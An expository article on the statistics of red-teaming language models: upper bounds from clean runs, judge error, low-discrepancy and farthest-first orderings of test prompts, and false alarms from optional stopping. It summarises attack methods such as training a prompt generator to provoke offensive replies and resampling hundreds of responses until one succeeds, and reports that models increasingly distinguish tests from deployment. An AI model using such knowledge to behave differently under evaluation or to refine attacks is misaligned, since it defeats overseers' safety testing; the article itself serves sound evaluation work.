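# Red-teaming campaigns with no fixed number of tests: ordering, stopping and adaptive choice of test prompts

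## What a red-teaming campaign is, and why its size is often unknown

Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. AI developers took the term from cybersecurity. Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, surveyed industry cases and the research literature and found that basic questions about what the term covers were still open. They also warned against treating the practice as a cure for every risk. With language models, which produce text in reply to text, red teaming mostly means sending prompts (written questions or requests) and judging the replies.

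A *campaign* is one organised run of such prompts against one AI system, with every response judged. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI sets one up with outside experts. The company chooses the testers, the areas of risk and the version of the model the testers will have, and gives them instructions, an interface and a format for their findings. Afterwards it turns the findings into repeatable tests.

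### The parts of a campaign

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes an early automated campaign to find out when a DeepMind chatbot gave offensive replies. A second language model wrote the prompts by continuing a list of questions to ask someone, until there were half a million distinct ones. The chatbot was the *target*, the system under test. A smaller model, trained to recognise offensive language, acted as *judge* and decided which replies were *failures*, meaning responses that break the rule in question. One prompt with its judged response is a *test*. The campaign recorded 18,444 failures, or 3.7% of the tests.

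Perez and colleagues then trained the question-writing model to provoke more offence, and one version drew offensive replies over 40% of the time. The chatbot was the same, but the questions had changed, and 78% of them now contained the word "invisible" (as in asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible). A *failure rate*, the share of tests that end in failure, therefore depends on both the target and how the prompts are drawn. Likewise, Perez and colleagues wrote that a run without failures is evidence of low risk "on the distribution of tested cases".

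### Searching and measuring

Some testers want to know whether the target fails at all, while others want to know how often it fails. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe searching for a failure as a kind of "existence proof", because one bad response is enough and testers don't have to say how typical it was. An attack success rate (the share of attacks that a judge counts as successful) is a meaningful estimate only if the testers have said which population of attacks it stands for.

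Practitioners at Microsoft separate measuring known harms from searching for new ones. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) points out that a benchmark, a standard set of test prompts, measures harms that have already been defined, while Microsoft's red team often looks for harms that have not. *AI Red Teaming* (2023), a paper from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives a similar account of Microsoft's practice. Microsoft used the failures found in weekly exploratory sprints as starting points for its measurement sets, but the sprints did not replace measurement at scale.

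The same tests are hard to use both for finding failures and for estimating how often they occur. Suppose a chatbot fails on 30% of requests written in one rare dialect and never fails otherwise, and the dialect makes up 2% of its traffic. The overall failure rate is then 0.6%. A hundred requests drawn at random from that traffic have only about a 45% chance of turning up any failure, because few of them are likely to be in the dialect. A tester who suspects the dialect and sends ten requests in it has a 97% chance. If three of those ten fail, the tester can estimate the failure rate for the dialect, but can't estimate the overall rate without also knowing how common the dialect is.

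A single failure can mean different things for the two purposes. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a preprint from the research lab of the security company APIsec, compares two hypotheses about a target, that its failure rate is 1% or that it is 0.5%. One failure in 520 random tests ends the search. As a measurement, it favours the safer hypothesis, 0.5%, by a factor of about seven, because a 1% rate would produce about five failures on average. If the two rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, one failure in 520 tests favours the worse hypothesis, 0.1%, but only by a factor of 1.5.

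### Two numbers nobody knows in advance

The *budget* of a campaign is the number of tests it can run. Often nobody can state it at the start, partly because each response has to be judged. Either a person with the right expertise reads each response, or the testers rely on an automatic judge and accept its mistakes. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, call the cost and time of annotation a major bottleneck; practitioners commonly use only 10 to 50 cases. Ahmad and colleagues also list time and money among the limits of red teaming with outside experts.

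The size of a campaign also depends on access. Testers can use a pre-release model only as long as the developer allows it, and Ahmad and colleagues note that an update can make findings on an earlier version obsolete. A release date can also end the work, whatever the testers had planned. The results affect the size too. An alarming response on the fifth test may justify another month of work, or testing may stop so that the team can fix the problem. Zhou and colleagues describe testers deciding how many cases to judge based on the cases they have judged so far.

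The number of attempts that a later attacker will make is also unknown. Chouldechova and colleagues examine an attack that drew 392 responses to each harmful request (eight samples under each of 49 model settings) and in effect needed only one of them to succeed. If each attempt works 1% of the time, the chance that at least one of 392 works is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%. They also sent 160 plain requests, with no attack technique, to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older open model from Meta, and sampled 50 responses to each at a setting that makes its output very varied. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. An earlier study had reported 31% for the same requests with a single response each, though with a somewhat different judge.

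Two targets with the same failure rate can differ greatly in how well they resist an attacker who keeps trying. Suppose both have a failure rate of 1%, but the first has a 1% chance of failing on each attempt at any prompt, while the second always fails on one prompt in a hundred and never on the rest. An attacker with one particular request and 392 tries has a 98% chance of success against the first target and a 1% chance against the second. A tester who sends 300 random prompts once each cannot tell the two targets apart. Sending the same prompts repeatedly would reveal the difference, but sending more prompts once each would not.

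### The fixed-size calculation

The standard calculation for a clean run takes a campaign whose size, n, the tester chose before starting, with prompts drawn independently and at random. If the failure rate is p, one test comes back clean with probability 1 − p, and all n do with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound, U, is the rate at which a clean run would have exactly a 5% chance:

(1 − U)^n = 0.05, and therefore U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

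Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − U) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996. For small U, ln(1 − U) is close to −U, so U is close to 3/n.

| Clean tests (n) | Exact 95% upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 0.58% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.10% |

Medicine has used this "rule of three" for decades. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting a series of more than 30 patients with no deaths or complications. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also works for subgroups, such as age and gender groups in drug trials. A subgroup has fewer cases, however, so its bound is higher. If a tester spreads 300 clean tests evenly over ten areas of risk, the overall bound is 1%, but each area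 has only 30 tests and a bound of nearly 10%.

A tighter bound on the failure rate requires proportionally more clean tests. According to Kaur, it takes 299 to get below 1%, 2,995 to get below 0.1%, and about 300,000 to reach one in a hundred thousand. The bound is also one-sided, because the matching lower bound is zero when no failure has been recorded, as *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) observes. A clean run is therefore always compatible with a target that never fails.

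The 95% describes how the procedure performs over many campaigns of the same fixed size. For example, a target that fails 1% of the time would pass every test in just under 5% of 300-test campaigns. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which applies the same formula to false alarms from detectors of AI-written text, states explicitly that the bound gives no probability for the rate itself.

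### What the calculation assumes

It assumes random, independent draws from a stated distribution, a number of tests that the tester fixed beforehand, and a judge who is right.

The distribution is the hardest of these to get right in practice. Kaur describes an extreme case in which all the failures lie in a region that test prompts almost never reach and real users almost always do. A test run with no failures then places no limit on failures in use. Kaur also compared two public benchmarks with about 9,000 real user queries. On one measure of shared vocabulary, benchmark prompts scored 0.18 for similarity to each other and 0.057 for similarity to the queries. The queries came from ordinary users, so the gap doesn't measure how close the benchmarks are to the real attacks they were designed to resemble. A newer difficulty is that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real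 deployment, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). A tester could then draw prompts from exactly the right population and still see behaviour that users will not.

Failures of the independence assumption are harder to notice. Testers often write prompts in families, with one template and many paraphrases, and a target that refuses one prompt in a family will probably refuse the others. The usual correction divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the family size and ρ is the correlation within a family. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 300 prompts carry about as much information as 88 independent ones. Kaur cautions that this is a rough approximation and that one should not simply put the reduced number into the exact formula, but correlation within families certainly makes clean runs easier to get.

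Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected recorded failure rate as TPR · p + FPR · (1 − p), where p is the true failure rate, TPR is the share of real failures that the judge catches, and FPR is the share of acceptable responses that it wrongly flags. In their example, two targets have the same true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. The recorded rates are 46% and 60% because the judge's errors are mostly missed failures on the first target and mostly false alarms on the second. When a run records no failures, only missed failures matter. If the judge catches 70% of failures and never raises a false alarm, 300 clean tests bound the true rate at 1.4%, instead of the 1% they would give with a perfect judge. In medicine, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* similarly advises readers of a zero count to ask how thorough the detection was, as well as how many patients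 took part and for how long.

### Three decisions in an open-ended campaign

A tester who doesn't know how many tests they will run has to decide what order to send the prompts in, when to stop, and whether to use earlier results to choose the next test. Each decision can violate an assumption of the calculation for a fixed-size campaign.

Order matters because the campaign may end at any point, leaving only the *prefix*, the tests completed by then. Twenty random draws from ten equally common areas of risk miss 1.2 areas on average, while a list that takes the areas in turn covers all ten in ten tests. But the tests are then no longer random draws. If the tester chose every prompt by design, (1 − p)^n is no longer the probability of a clean run, and a claim about prompts outside the list needs other support, such as an argument that similar prompts get similar responses.

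Stopping in response to results breaks the assumption that n was fixed. The bound still holds if the tester reports it only when the whole campaign has been clean, because it can then be wrong only if the opening stretch of tests was improbably lucky. It can become invalid when the tester continues after failures. Suppose a tester sets each failure aside as a known problem, leaves the target unchanged, and restarts the count until 300 tests in a row are clean. A target with a 1% failure rate will eventually produce such a run, after about 1,940 tests on average, so the tester will always end up reporting a bound just under 1%, which is wrong. *Two Conformal Constructions* therefore requires a sequential procedure, one built for repeated looks at the data, whenever outcomes decide when an audit stops.

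When earlier responses determine the next prompt, the prompts are no longer independent or drawn from the stated distribution. Zhou and colleagues conclude that tests chosen this way cannot support claims about average performance. Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that attacks built on nonsense text produce confused replies, which judges mistake for successes. If so, a search that follows recorded successes would drift towards prompts that cause these mistakes.

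Kaur proposes counting runs of the whole procedure instead of prompts. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, each chosen in light of the last, has run one trial, and a second trial means starting afresh with a different operator or random seed. One trial can still be strong evidence. If a procedure breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, an unsuccessful run is nine times as likely when the target is acceptable as when it is unsafe. Getting equally strong evidence from random prompts would take about 4,400 with no failures, when the choice is between failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. The 90% and 10% are illustrative, and the strength of the evidence depends on them. If a procedure breaks 90% of both kinds of model, an unsuccessful run provides no evidence. Testers can estimate the rate for unsafe models by running the procedure on a model they know to be unsafe. According to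 Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish the rate.

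## The mathematics of test orders that are well spread wherever they are cut off

Suppose a tester can smoothly vary one feature of a prompt, such as the share written in a second language, from 0 to 1. Each test is a point in that range, and a campaign is a list of points that may end after any test. The tester therefore wants the points tested so far to be well spread at every stage. Mathematicians have worked on the same problem since the 1930s, mostly for numerical integration, which estimates the average of a function from its values at a limited number of points.

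### Covering radius and discrepancy

The *covering radius* is the largest distance from any point of the range to its nearest test. If it is 0.1, every possible setting of the feature is within 0.1 of one that the tester has tried. The *discrepancy* is the largest gap between the share of tests in a region and the share that the region ought to have. The most common version, the star discrepancy, looks only at intervals that start at 0:

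D*(n) = the largest value, over all x, of | (number of tests below x)/n − x |.

A small covering radius means no region goes untested, while a low discrepancy means the tests are representative. Suppose a tester spaces 11 tests evenly from 0 to 1 and then sends 89 more with settings between 0 and 0.1. The covering radius is at most 0.05, but 91% of the tests lie in a tenth of the range, so the discrepancy is about 0.81.

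On a line, low discrepancy also guarantees good coverage. The share of tests below x stays the same as x moves across an empty gap of width g, so the discrepancy must be at least g/2, which is the covering radius of that gap. This guarantee becomes weak with many features. If there are ten features, the corner of the space where all ten are below 0.5 takes up 1/1,024 of the volume. Leaving that corner empty could add only about 0.001 to the discrepancy, although the corner is half as wide as the whole space in every direction.

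The measure that matters depends on whether the tester is searching for failures or estimating how common they are. In the earlier example of a dialect that makes up 2% of a chatbot's traffic, a list representative of the traffic has two dialect prompts in its first 100. A list built for coverage reaches the dialect early if dialect prompts are unlike the others, but its share of dialect prompts may be far from 2%.

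For estimation, discrepancy limits the error directly. Faure, Kritzer and Pillichshammer (2015), in *From van der Corput to modern constructions of sequences*, give the Koksma–Hlawka inequality:

| average over the tests − true average | ≤ V · D*(n),

where V is the total amount by which the function rises and falls over the range. For a target that always passes or always fails at a given setting, V is the number of switches between passing and failing. If the target fails only when the second language makes up between 40% and 60% of the request, V is 2, and a discrepancy of 0.01 puts the measured failure rate within two percentage points of the true one.

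### Reversing binary digits

If a tester runs the eight settings 0, 1/8, 2/8, ..., 7/8 in increasing order and has to stop after four, nothing above 3/8 has been tested. In the order 0, 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8, 5/8, 3/8, 7/8, the first four settings are evenly spaced, a quarter of the range apart.

Johannes van der Corput published the rule behind this second order in 1935. Number the tests from 0, write each number in binary, and reverse its digits behind the point. Test 1 becomes 0.1 in binary, which is 1/2. Test 2 is 10 in binary and becomes 0.01, or 1/4. Test 3 is 11 and becomes 0.11, or 3/4, and test 4 is 100 and becomes 0.001, or 1/8. If n has the binary digits n₀, n₁, n₂, ..., starting from the last, then its position is

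y(n) = n₀/2 + n₁/4 + n₂/8 + ...

The rule works because the last binary digit of a number changes at every step as one counts. The reversal puts this digit first, where it determines which half of the range the test falls in, so successive tests alternate between the halves. The last two digits determine the quarter, and they run through all four combinations in every four consecutive tests. In general, any 2^m consecutive tests include exactly one in each of 2^m equal intervals, wherever they start in the list, so the tests run after a campaign pauses and resumes are also well spread.

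The table shows how the two orders build up to the same eight tests. For the left-to-right order, the covering radius and discrepancy happen to be equal at every size.

| Tests completed | Left to right: both measures | Van der Corput: covering radius | Van der Corput: discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
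| 6 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

The fifth test in van der Corput's order makes the discrepancy worse, because three of the five tests now lie at or below 1/4.

### The price of not knowing n

A tester who knows n can do better by placing the tests at the midpoints of n equal intervals, which gives a discrepancy of 1/(2n), the lowest possible. But the best two-point set is 1/4 and 3/4, and the best three-point set is 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6. These sets share no points, so a tester who has already sent the best two tests can't get the best three by adding another. *Discrepancy of Digital Sequences* (2019) describes the problem with fixed n as static and the open-ended one as dynamic.

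Wolfgang Schmidt showed in 1972 that this disadvantage keeps growing. There is a constant c > 0 such that, for every infinite sequence, the discrepancy exceeds c · (log n)/n for infinitely many n. So no ordering can keep its discrepancy at order 1/n forever. Larcher and Puchhammer (2015), in *An improved bound for the star discrepancy of sequences*, proved that the best possible constant is above 0.0656, and a known sequence shows that it is below 0.222. The discrepancy can still be lower at some n. At powers of two, van der Corput's order has a discrepancy of exactly 1/n, only twice that of the best fixed set.

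The theorem matters little for campaigns of realistic size. At n = 1,000, the proven constant gives a discrepancy of 0.00045, which is below the 0.0005 of the best fixed set, so the theorem adds no constraint. The actual discrepancy depends on the order chosen. Faure and colleagues quote a bound by Robert Tijdeman that n · D*(n) for van der Corput's order is at most (log n)/(3 log 2) + 1, which gives a discrepancy of at most 0.0043 for 1,000 tests. A thousand independent random points typically have a discrepancy of about 0.027. A tester who doesn't know n and uses van der Corput's order therefore gets at most about nine times the discrepancy of the best fixed set, while random draws typically give more than fifty times as much.

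*Neural Low-Discrepancy Sequences* (Van Huffel, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with d features, standard constructions of fixed sets reach a discrepancy of order (log n)^(d−1)/n, while standard sequences reach order (log n)^d/n. Sequences have the extra factor of log n because an open-ended list must also be balanced over time. If a tester records each test's place in the list as one more coordinate, a sequence with d features becomes a fixed set with d + 1, and a region that the early tests neglected shows up as a box with too few points.

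Van Huffel and colleagues compared the two kinds of design with four features. A set that a neural network had optimised for 1,024 points had the lowest discrepancy at that size, but at most smaller sizes it was no better than standard sequences. They then trained a network to minimise the average discrepancy over all prefixes up to a maximum length, and its order had lower discrepancy than the classical sequences at every length they reported. The method lets the user weight some prefixes more heavily, so a tester who expects to be cut off between 200 and 400 tests could optimise for that range.

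### Several features at once

John Halton's extension of van der Corput's rule uses a different number base for each feature, usually the prime numbers 2, 3, 5 and so on. With two features, the first six tests are (0, 0), (1/2, 1/3), (1/4, 2/3), (3/4, 1/9), (1/8, 4/9) and (5/8, 7/9). Dividing the square into two columns and three rows gives six cells with one test in each. The bases must have no common factor. With base 2 for both features, the two values would always be equal, so all the tests would lie on the diagonal.

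Halton's order gets worse as features are added. The twentieth prime is 71, so the twentieth feature takes the values 0, 1/71, 2/71 and so on, and the first 36 tests all fall in the lower half of its range, as they would in a left-to-right grid. The nineteenth feature, in base 67, takes nearly the same values in these tests. Faure and colleagues describe such correlations between the later features as a known disadvantage, and the usual remedy is to permute the digits in each base.

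Ilya Sobol' found a way to use base 2 for every feature, which Cheng and Druzdzel (2000) describe in *Computational Investigation of Low-Discrepancy Sequences in Simulation Algorithms for Bayesian Networks*. Each feature has its own list of binary fractions, called direction numbers. To find a feature's value for test n, one writes n in binary, takes the direction number for each digit that is 1, and combines them by exclusive-or (which gives 1 where two digits differ and 0 where they agree). The direction numbers 0.1, 0.01, 0.001, ... give van der Corput's order. If the first feature uses these and the second uses 0.1, 0.11, 0.101, ..., the first four tests are (0, 0), (1/2, 1/2), (1/4, 3/4) and (3/4, 1/4). Each quarter of each feature's range then contains one test, and so does each quadrant of the square.

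Sobol' prefixes are best balanced at powers of two because each successive block of 2^m tests puts the same number of tests in every box of certain regular divisions of the space. Partway through a block, some boxes have received their tests and others have not. In van der Corput's order, which is the first coordinate of a Sobol' sequence, the discrepancy is 0.0078 after 128 tests and again after 192, when another block of 64 is complete, but 0.0116 after 200. Van Huffel and colleagues report that among the first 16,384 points of this order, no size between two powers of two has a lower discrepancy than the smaller power. A tester who can influence when the campaign ends should therefore finish the current block. Stopping at 200 makes the balance slightly worse, but the discrepancy is still well below the value of about 0.06 that is typical of 200 random points.

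### Farthest-first ordering of a pool of prompts

Most campaigns use a pool of written prompts rather than a set of adjustable features. Testers can give each prompt a position using its *embedding*, a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a language model computes from the text. Developers train embedding models to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings, so testers can use the distance between two lists as a measure of how different the texts are.

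Farthest-first ordering uses nothing but these distances:

1. Choose any prompt to start with.
2. For every other prompt in the pool, record the distance to the nearest prompt already chosen.
3. Choose the prompt with the largest recorded distance.
4. Update the recorded distances and return to step 3.

In each round, the tester only needs to compute each prompt's distance from the prompt just chosen. The largest recorded distance is also the covering radius of the list so far, so the tester always knows how well the list covers the pool.

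Teofilo Gonzalez proved in 1985 that every prefix of this list has a covering radius at most twice the best possible for its size. Let r be the covering radius after n choices, so that some prompt q is at distance r from its nearest chosen prompt. Adding prompts to the list can only reduce that distance, so q was at least r away from the chosen prompts at every earlier step. The algorithm always picks a prompt farthest from those already chosen, so each prompt it picked instead of q was also at least r away from all those before it. The n chosen prompts and q are therefore n + 1 prompts that are all at least r apart.

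Now take any other set of n prompts, including the best one, and assign each of the n + 1 prompts to the nearest member of that set. The set has only n members, so two of the n + 1 prompts must share one. Those two are at least r apart, so by the triangle inequality their distances to the shared member add up to at least r, and one of these distances is at least r/2. The covering radius of any n prompts is therefore at least r/2. The argument works for every n, and the list does not depend on n.

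If nine prompts sit at positions 0 to 8 on a line and the first choice is 0, the next choices are 8, 4, 2 (tied with 6) and then 6.

| Prompts chosen | Farthest-first list | Covering radius | Best possible | A best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 0, 8 | 4 | 2 | 2, 6 |
| 3 | 0, 8, 4 | 2 | 1 | 1, 4, 7 |
| 4 | 0, 8, 4, 2 | 2 | 1 | 1, 4, 7 and any other |
| 5 | 0, 8, 4, 2, 6 | 1 | 1 | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 |

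The radius is exactly twice the optimum for the first four sizes, so the factor of two can't be improved for this method. Starting at 4 would help only with the first test. For distances in general, no fast algorithm can guarantee a smaller factor even when n is known, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Not knowing the number of tests in advance therefore doesn't weaken the coverage guarantee that a fast method can give. For discrepancy, Schmidt's theorem shows that the loss from not knowing it grows without limit.

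### Kernel herding and rotation through topics

Farthest-first ordering pays no attention to how common a kind of prompt is. Kernel herding does, and it aims at low discrepancy. It needs a *kernel*, a function k(x, y) that scores the similarity of two prompts, and a reference population, such as a sample of real traffic. Let m(x) be the average similarity of prompt x to that population. When every prompt has the same similarity to itself, the next choice after n tests is the prompt that maximises

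m(x) − [k(x₁, x) + ... + k(xₙ, x)]/(n + 1).

A prompt scores well if it resembles much of the traffic and doesn't resemble the tests already chosen. *Stein Points* (Chen, Mackey and colleagues, 2018) explains that herding is a form of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a standard optimisation method. Each step moves the average of the chosen points a little way towards the candidate that reduces the discrepancy fastest.

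Suppose traffic consists of 60% medical, 25% legal and 15% financial questions, and that two questions have similarity 1 if they share a topic and 0 otherwise. Medical questions start with the highest score, 0.6. After one medical test their score falls to 0.6 − 1/2 = 0.1, so a legal question comes next with 0.25. The first eight tests are medical, legal, medical, financial, medical, medical, legal and medical. All three topics appear within the first four tests, and the shares after eight are 62.5%, 25% and 12.5%. Farthest-first ordering would pick one prompt from each topic, after which every remaining prompt would be at distance zero from one already picked.

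The discrepancy here is a kernel version, the *maximum mean discrepancy*. It bounds the error of the measured average as before, provided the failure probability varies smoothly in the kernel's sense. Pronzato (2022), in *Performance analysis of greedy algorithms for minimising a Maximum Mean Discrepancy*, considers open-ended lists and notes that a user can stop once the approximation is good enough. For a finite pool, he proves error bounds of order 1/n for variants of herding with suitable weights, and for equal weights under an additional condition on the pool. Random draws achieve order 1/√n. But the constant in front of 1/n depends on the pool, so one can't tell from the rate alone how many tests it takes to do better than random draws.

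If the number of tests, n, is known, a tester can choose the whole set together. In *Optimizing Kernel Discrepancies via Subset Selection*, Chen, Clément and colleagues (2025) start with a random subset of the required size and keep swapping one member for an outsider as long as the discrepancy falls. A tester can't swap out prompts already sent, and the finished subset has no particular order. The paper uses the kernel discrepancy because the star discrepancy is impractical to compute with many features. The best exact algorithm takes about n^(1+d/2) steps for n points with d features, which is 10^33 steps for 1,000 points with 20 features.

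Rotation through topic groups needs neither distances nor a kernel. The tester sorts the pool into groups and works in rounds. In each round, the tester puts the groups in a new random order and sends one randomly drawn prompt from each. Wherever the campaign ends, no group is more than one test ahead of another. If the last round is incomplete, chance determines which groups are left out of it. A group that accounts for more traffic can have several places in each round.

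Suppose a target always fails on one of ten equally common topics and never on the others. A complete round of one test per topic produces exactly one failure in ten tests, which matches the true rate, while ten random draws have a 35% chance of producing none. The benefit of rotation depends on the grouping, however. If the failures are concentrated in a small part of one group, rotation finds them no faster than random draws within that group.

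### Hundreds of dimensions

The guarantees for Sobol' and similar orders weaken as the number of features grows. Cheng and Druzdzel note that with 20 features, (log n)^20/n remains larger than the 1/√n of random sampling until n reaches 10^75. This is correct for base-10 logarithms; with natural logarithms, the figure is about 10^93. Faure and colleagues give a later bound that includes all its constants, but for 1,000 tests and 20 features its first term alone exceeds 100 million, while a discrepancy can never exceed 1.

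The balance in blocks is lost too. With more than two features, no order in base 2 can put exactly one test in every box of every regular division. The boxes have to be larger, with 2^t tests in each, and Faure and colleagues quote a lower limit for t that grows with the number of features. The limit is 7 for 20 features, so the order guarantees no balance within the first 128 tests. For 768 features, a common length for an embedding, t is at least 376, and no campaign could run the 2^376 tests needed before the guarantee applies.

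These are limits on what anyone can guarantee, and results in practice have often been much better. Cheng and Druzdzel cite successes in high-dimensional problems from finance and physics. In their own experiments, on probability models with between 5 and 179 variables, Sobol' points were significantly more accurate than random ones. Sadikov (2026), in *LLM-Guided Evolutionary Program Synthesis for Quasi-Monte Carlo Design*, priced a financial option that depended on 32 variables. Increasing the number of standard Sobol' points from 32 to 8,192 reduced the mean squared error about 5,500-fold, whereas independent random points would be expected to reduce it 256-fold. The usual explanation, given by Van Huffel and colleagues, is that often only a few variables matter much. An option price also varies fairly smoothly, whereas a test result is either a pass or a failure. Success in finance is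 therefore weak evidence that spreading out test prompts will help, and experiments with prompts are needed to find out.

Farthest-first ordering keeps the covering radius within a factor of two of the best possible in any number of dimensions, but this guarantee is of little use when even the best possible radius is large. Halving the covering radius of a filled cube with d features takes about 2^d times as many tests, or about a million times as many for 20 features. Distances also become less informative in high dimensions. Two random points in a 768-dimensional unit cube are about 11.3 apart, with a standard deviation of only 0.24, so the farthest point is hardly farther than the rest. Real prompts, however, cluster by topic and language instead of spreading evenly through the embedding space, and farthest-first ordering can use those clusters.

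### Odd prompts and misleading distances

Farthest-first ordering tends to pick the prompts least like the rest of the pool early. If nine prompts sit at positions 0 to 8 and a tenth at position 100, the tenth comes second whichever of the nine starts the list. In a real pool, such a prompt may be an unusual and valuable attack, but it may also be garbled text, a formatting error or an extremely long document. A short campaign runs only the first part of the list, which can consist largely of these. The judge may also be least reliable on them, if Chouldechova and colleagues are right that confused replies to nonsense text are often mistaken for successful attacks. A tester can clean the pool first, or ignore the most distant few percent when choosing the next prompt. Herding is less prone to this problem because an isolated prompt resembles almost none of the traffic and so scores low.

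A more basic problem is that prompts with similar embeddings may fail at very different rates. Coverage supports conclusions about untested prompts only under a further assumption, such as that the failure probability changes by at most L per unit of distance. If the covering radius is r, the failure probability of every prompt in the pool is then within L · r of that of its nearest tested prompt. With L = 1 and r = 0.3, an untested prompt could fail up to 30 percentage points more often than its nearest tested neighbour, and that neighbour may itself sometimes fail even if it passed a single test.

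Nobody knows L for a real target, and it may be very large. Embedding models capture mainly what a text is about, while a target's behaviour can also depend on how a request is phrased. Two versions of a dangerous question may lie close together even though the target refuses one and answers the other, and prompts on different subjects may lie far apart even though they exploit the same weakness. A tester can check for the first problem by comparing the results of close neighbours. If these differ about as often as the results of randomly chosen pairs, the embedding gives little information about where this target fails.

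### Error bars for a spread-out list

A deterministic list gives one estimate of the failure rate and no indication of its accuracy. The usual formula for the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), applies only to independent draws, and these tests are deliberately not independent. The Koksma–Hlawka inequality can't be used to calculate an error bound either, because V is unknown, and with two or more features it is infinite for almost any failure region whose boundary isn't parallel to the axes.

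The solution is to randomise the list several times in a way that preserves its spread. The simplest method is a random shift, which adds the same random number to every point and wraps values above 1 round to the start. A shift of 0.3 turns 0, 1/2, 1/4, 3/4 into 0.3, 0.8, 0.55, 0.05, and the points are still a quarter of the range apart. Scrambling is a more thorough method. A coin toss decides whether to swap the two halves of the range, along with the points in them. The quarters within each half are then swapped or left in place in the same way, with a separate toss for each half, and so on for smaller divisions. After either method, each point is equally likely to fall anywhere in the range, so the average result has no systematic error, and the points as a group remain well spread.

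A tester can estimate the error from independent repeats. Suppose a tester runs eight separately scrambled lists of 64 tests each and records 3, 5, 4, 6, 4, 5, 3 and 6 failures. The overall failure rate is 7.0%. The variation between the eight counts gives a standard error of 0.66 percentage points and, with the wider multiplier needed for only eight values, a 95% interval of about ±1.6 points. Treating the 512 tests as independent draws would have given ±2.2 points. However, each list of 64 covers the space less finely than one list of 512 would. Van Huffel and colleagues averaged over 32 scrambled lists, and Sadikov used up to 10,000 randomisations, which is feasible only when each test needs very few resources. If the budget is unknown, the tester can run the first test of each list, then the second of each, and so on, so that about the same number of tests from each list have been run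 whenever the campaign ends.

Randomising is harder with a pool of prompts. Starting farthest-first ordering from a random prompt isn't enough, because the outlier at position 100 will always be among the first two tests, although it makes up only a tenth of the pool. So averaging over such lists won't give the pool's failure rate. Rotation through topic groups already includes randomisation. For any n fixed in advance, the average result is an unbiased estimate of the failure rate with all groups weighted equally, and the variation within each group provides the standard error. If the results influence when the campaign ends, the tester needs anytime-valid methods adapted to grouped tests.

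## The mathematics of stopping early

A well-spread order helps a tester whose money or access runs out without warning, but not one whose results determine when the campaign ends. A *stopping rule* is the rule, stated or not, that a tester uses after each result to decide whether to go on. In most of statistics, two campaigns with the same prompts and responses can support different conclusions if their stopping rules differ, although many Bayesian statisticians disagree.

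### Looking until a test rejects

If a hypothesis is true, a significance test at the 5% level rejects it at most 5% of the time. This *false-alarm rate* applies when the tester looks at the results once, at a sample size chosen beforehand. A tester who looks after every batch and stops at the first rejection has many chances to reject a true hypothesis.

Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated in 1969 how quickly the false alarms accumulate for normally distributed data. The table gives some of their results, as quoted in the textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis*. The figure for ten looks comes from a 1974 article by McPherson, as described in the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*.

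| Equally spaced looks | Chance of at least one false rejection |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 14.2% |
| 10 | nearly 20% |
| 100 | 37.4% |
| 1,000 | 53.0% |

Recent simulations in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026) gave a similar false-alarm rate, 37.6% with 100 looks at a comparison of two groups. The rate climbs more slowly for pass/fail results, because a test on only a few results usually has a false-alarm rate below its nominal 5%. *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (Statistics in Seattle, 2014) simulated fair coin tosses with a test after every toss. The test had rejected fairness in about 17% of the runs by 50 tosses and 23% by 100.

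Suppose a developer will release a target once a significance test at the 5% level rejects the hypothesis that the target's failure rate is at least 5%. With a fixed number of tests, the target passes after 59 tests with no failures, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. It also passes after 93 tests with one failure, or 124 with two. If the tester picks one of these sizes beforehand, a target that fails exactly 5% of the time has less than a 5% chance of passing. If the tester checks after every result and stops as soon as the target passes, that chance rises to 7.5% by the 93rd test, 9.3% by the 124th and 12.6% by the 208th.

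With unlimited looks, the chance of a false rejection tends to 1. Suppose a tester looks after 100 tests, then 10,000, then 1,000,000, and so on. At each later look, 99% of the results are new, so the tester has a nearly fresh 5% chance of a false rejection. The chance of avoiding one across k looks is about 0.95^k, which shrinks to zero as k grows. Closely spaced looks share most of their data, so the chance of a false rejection rises more slowly and is only 53% after a thousand looks.

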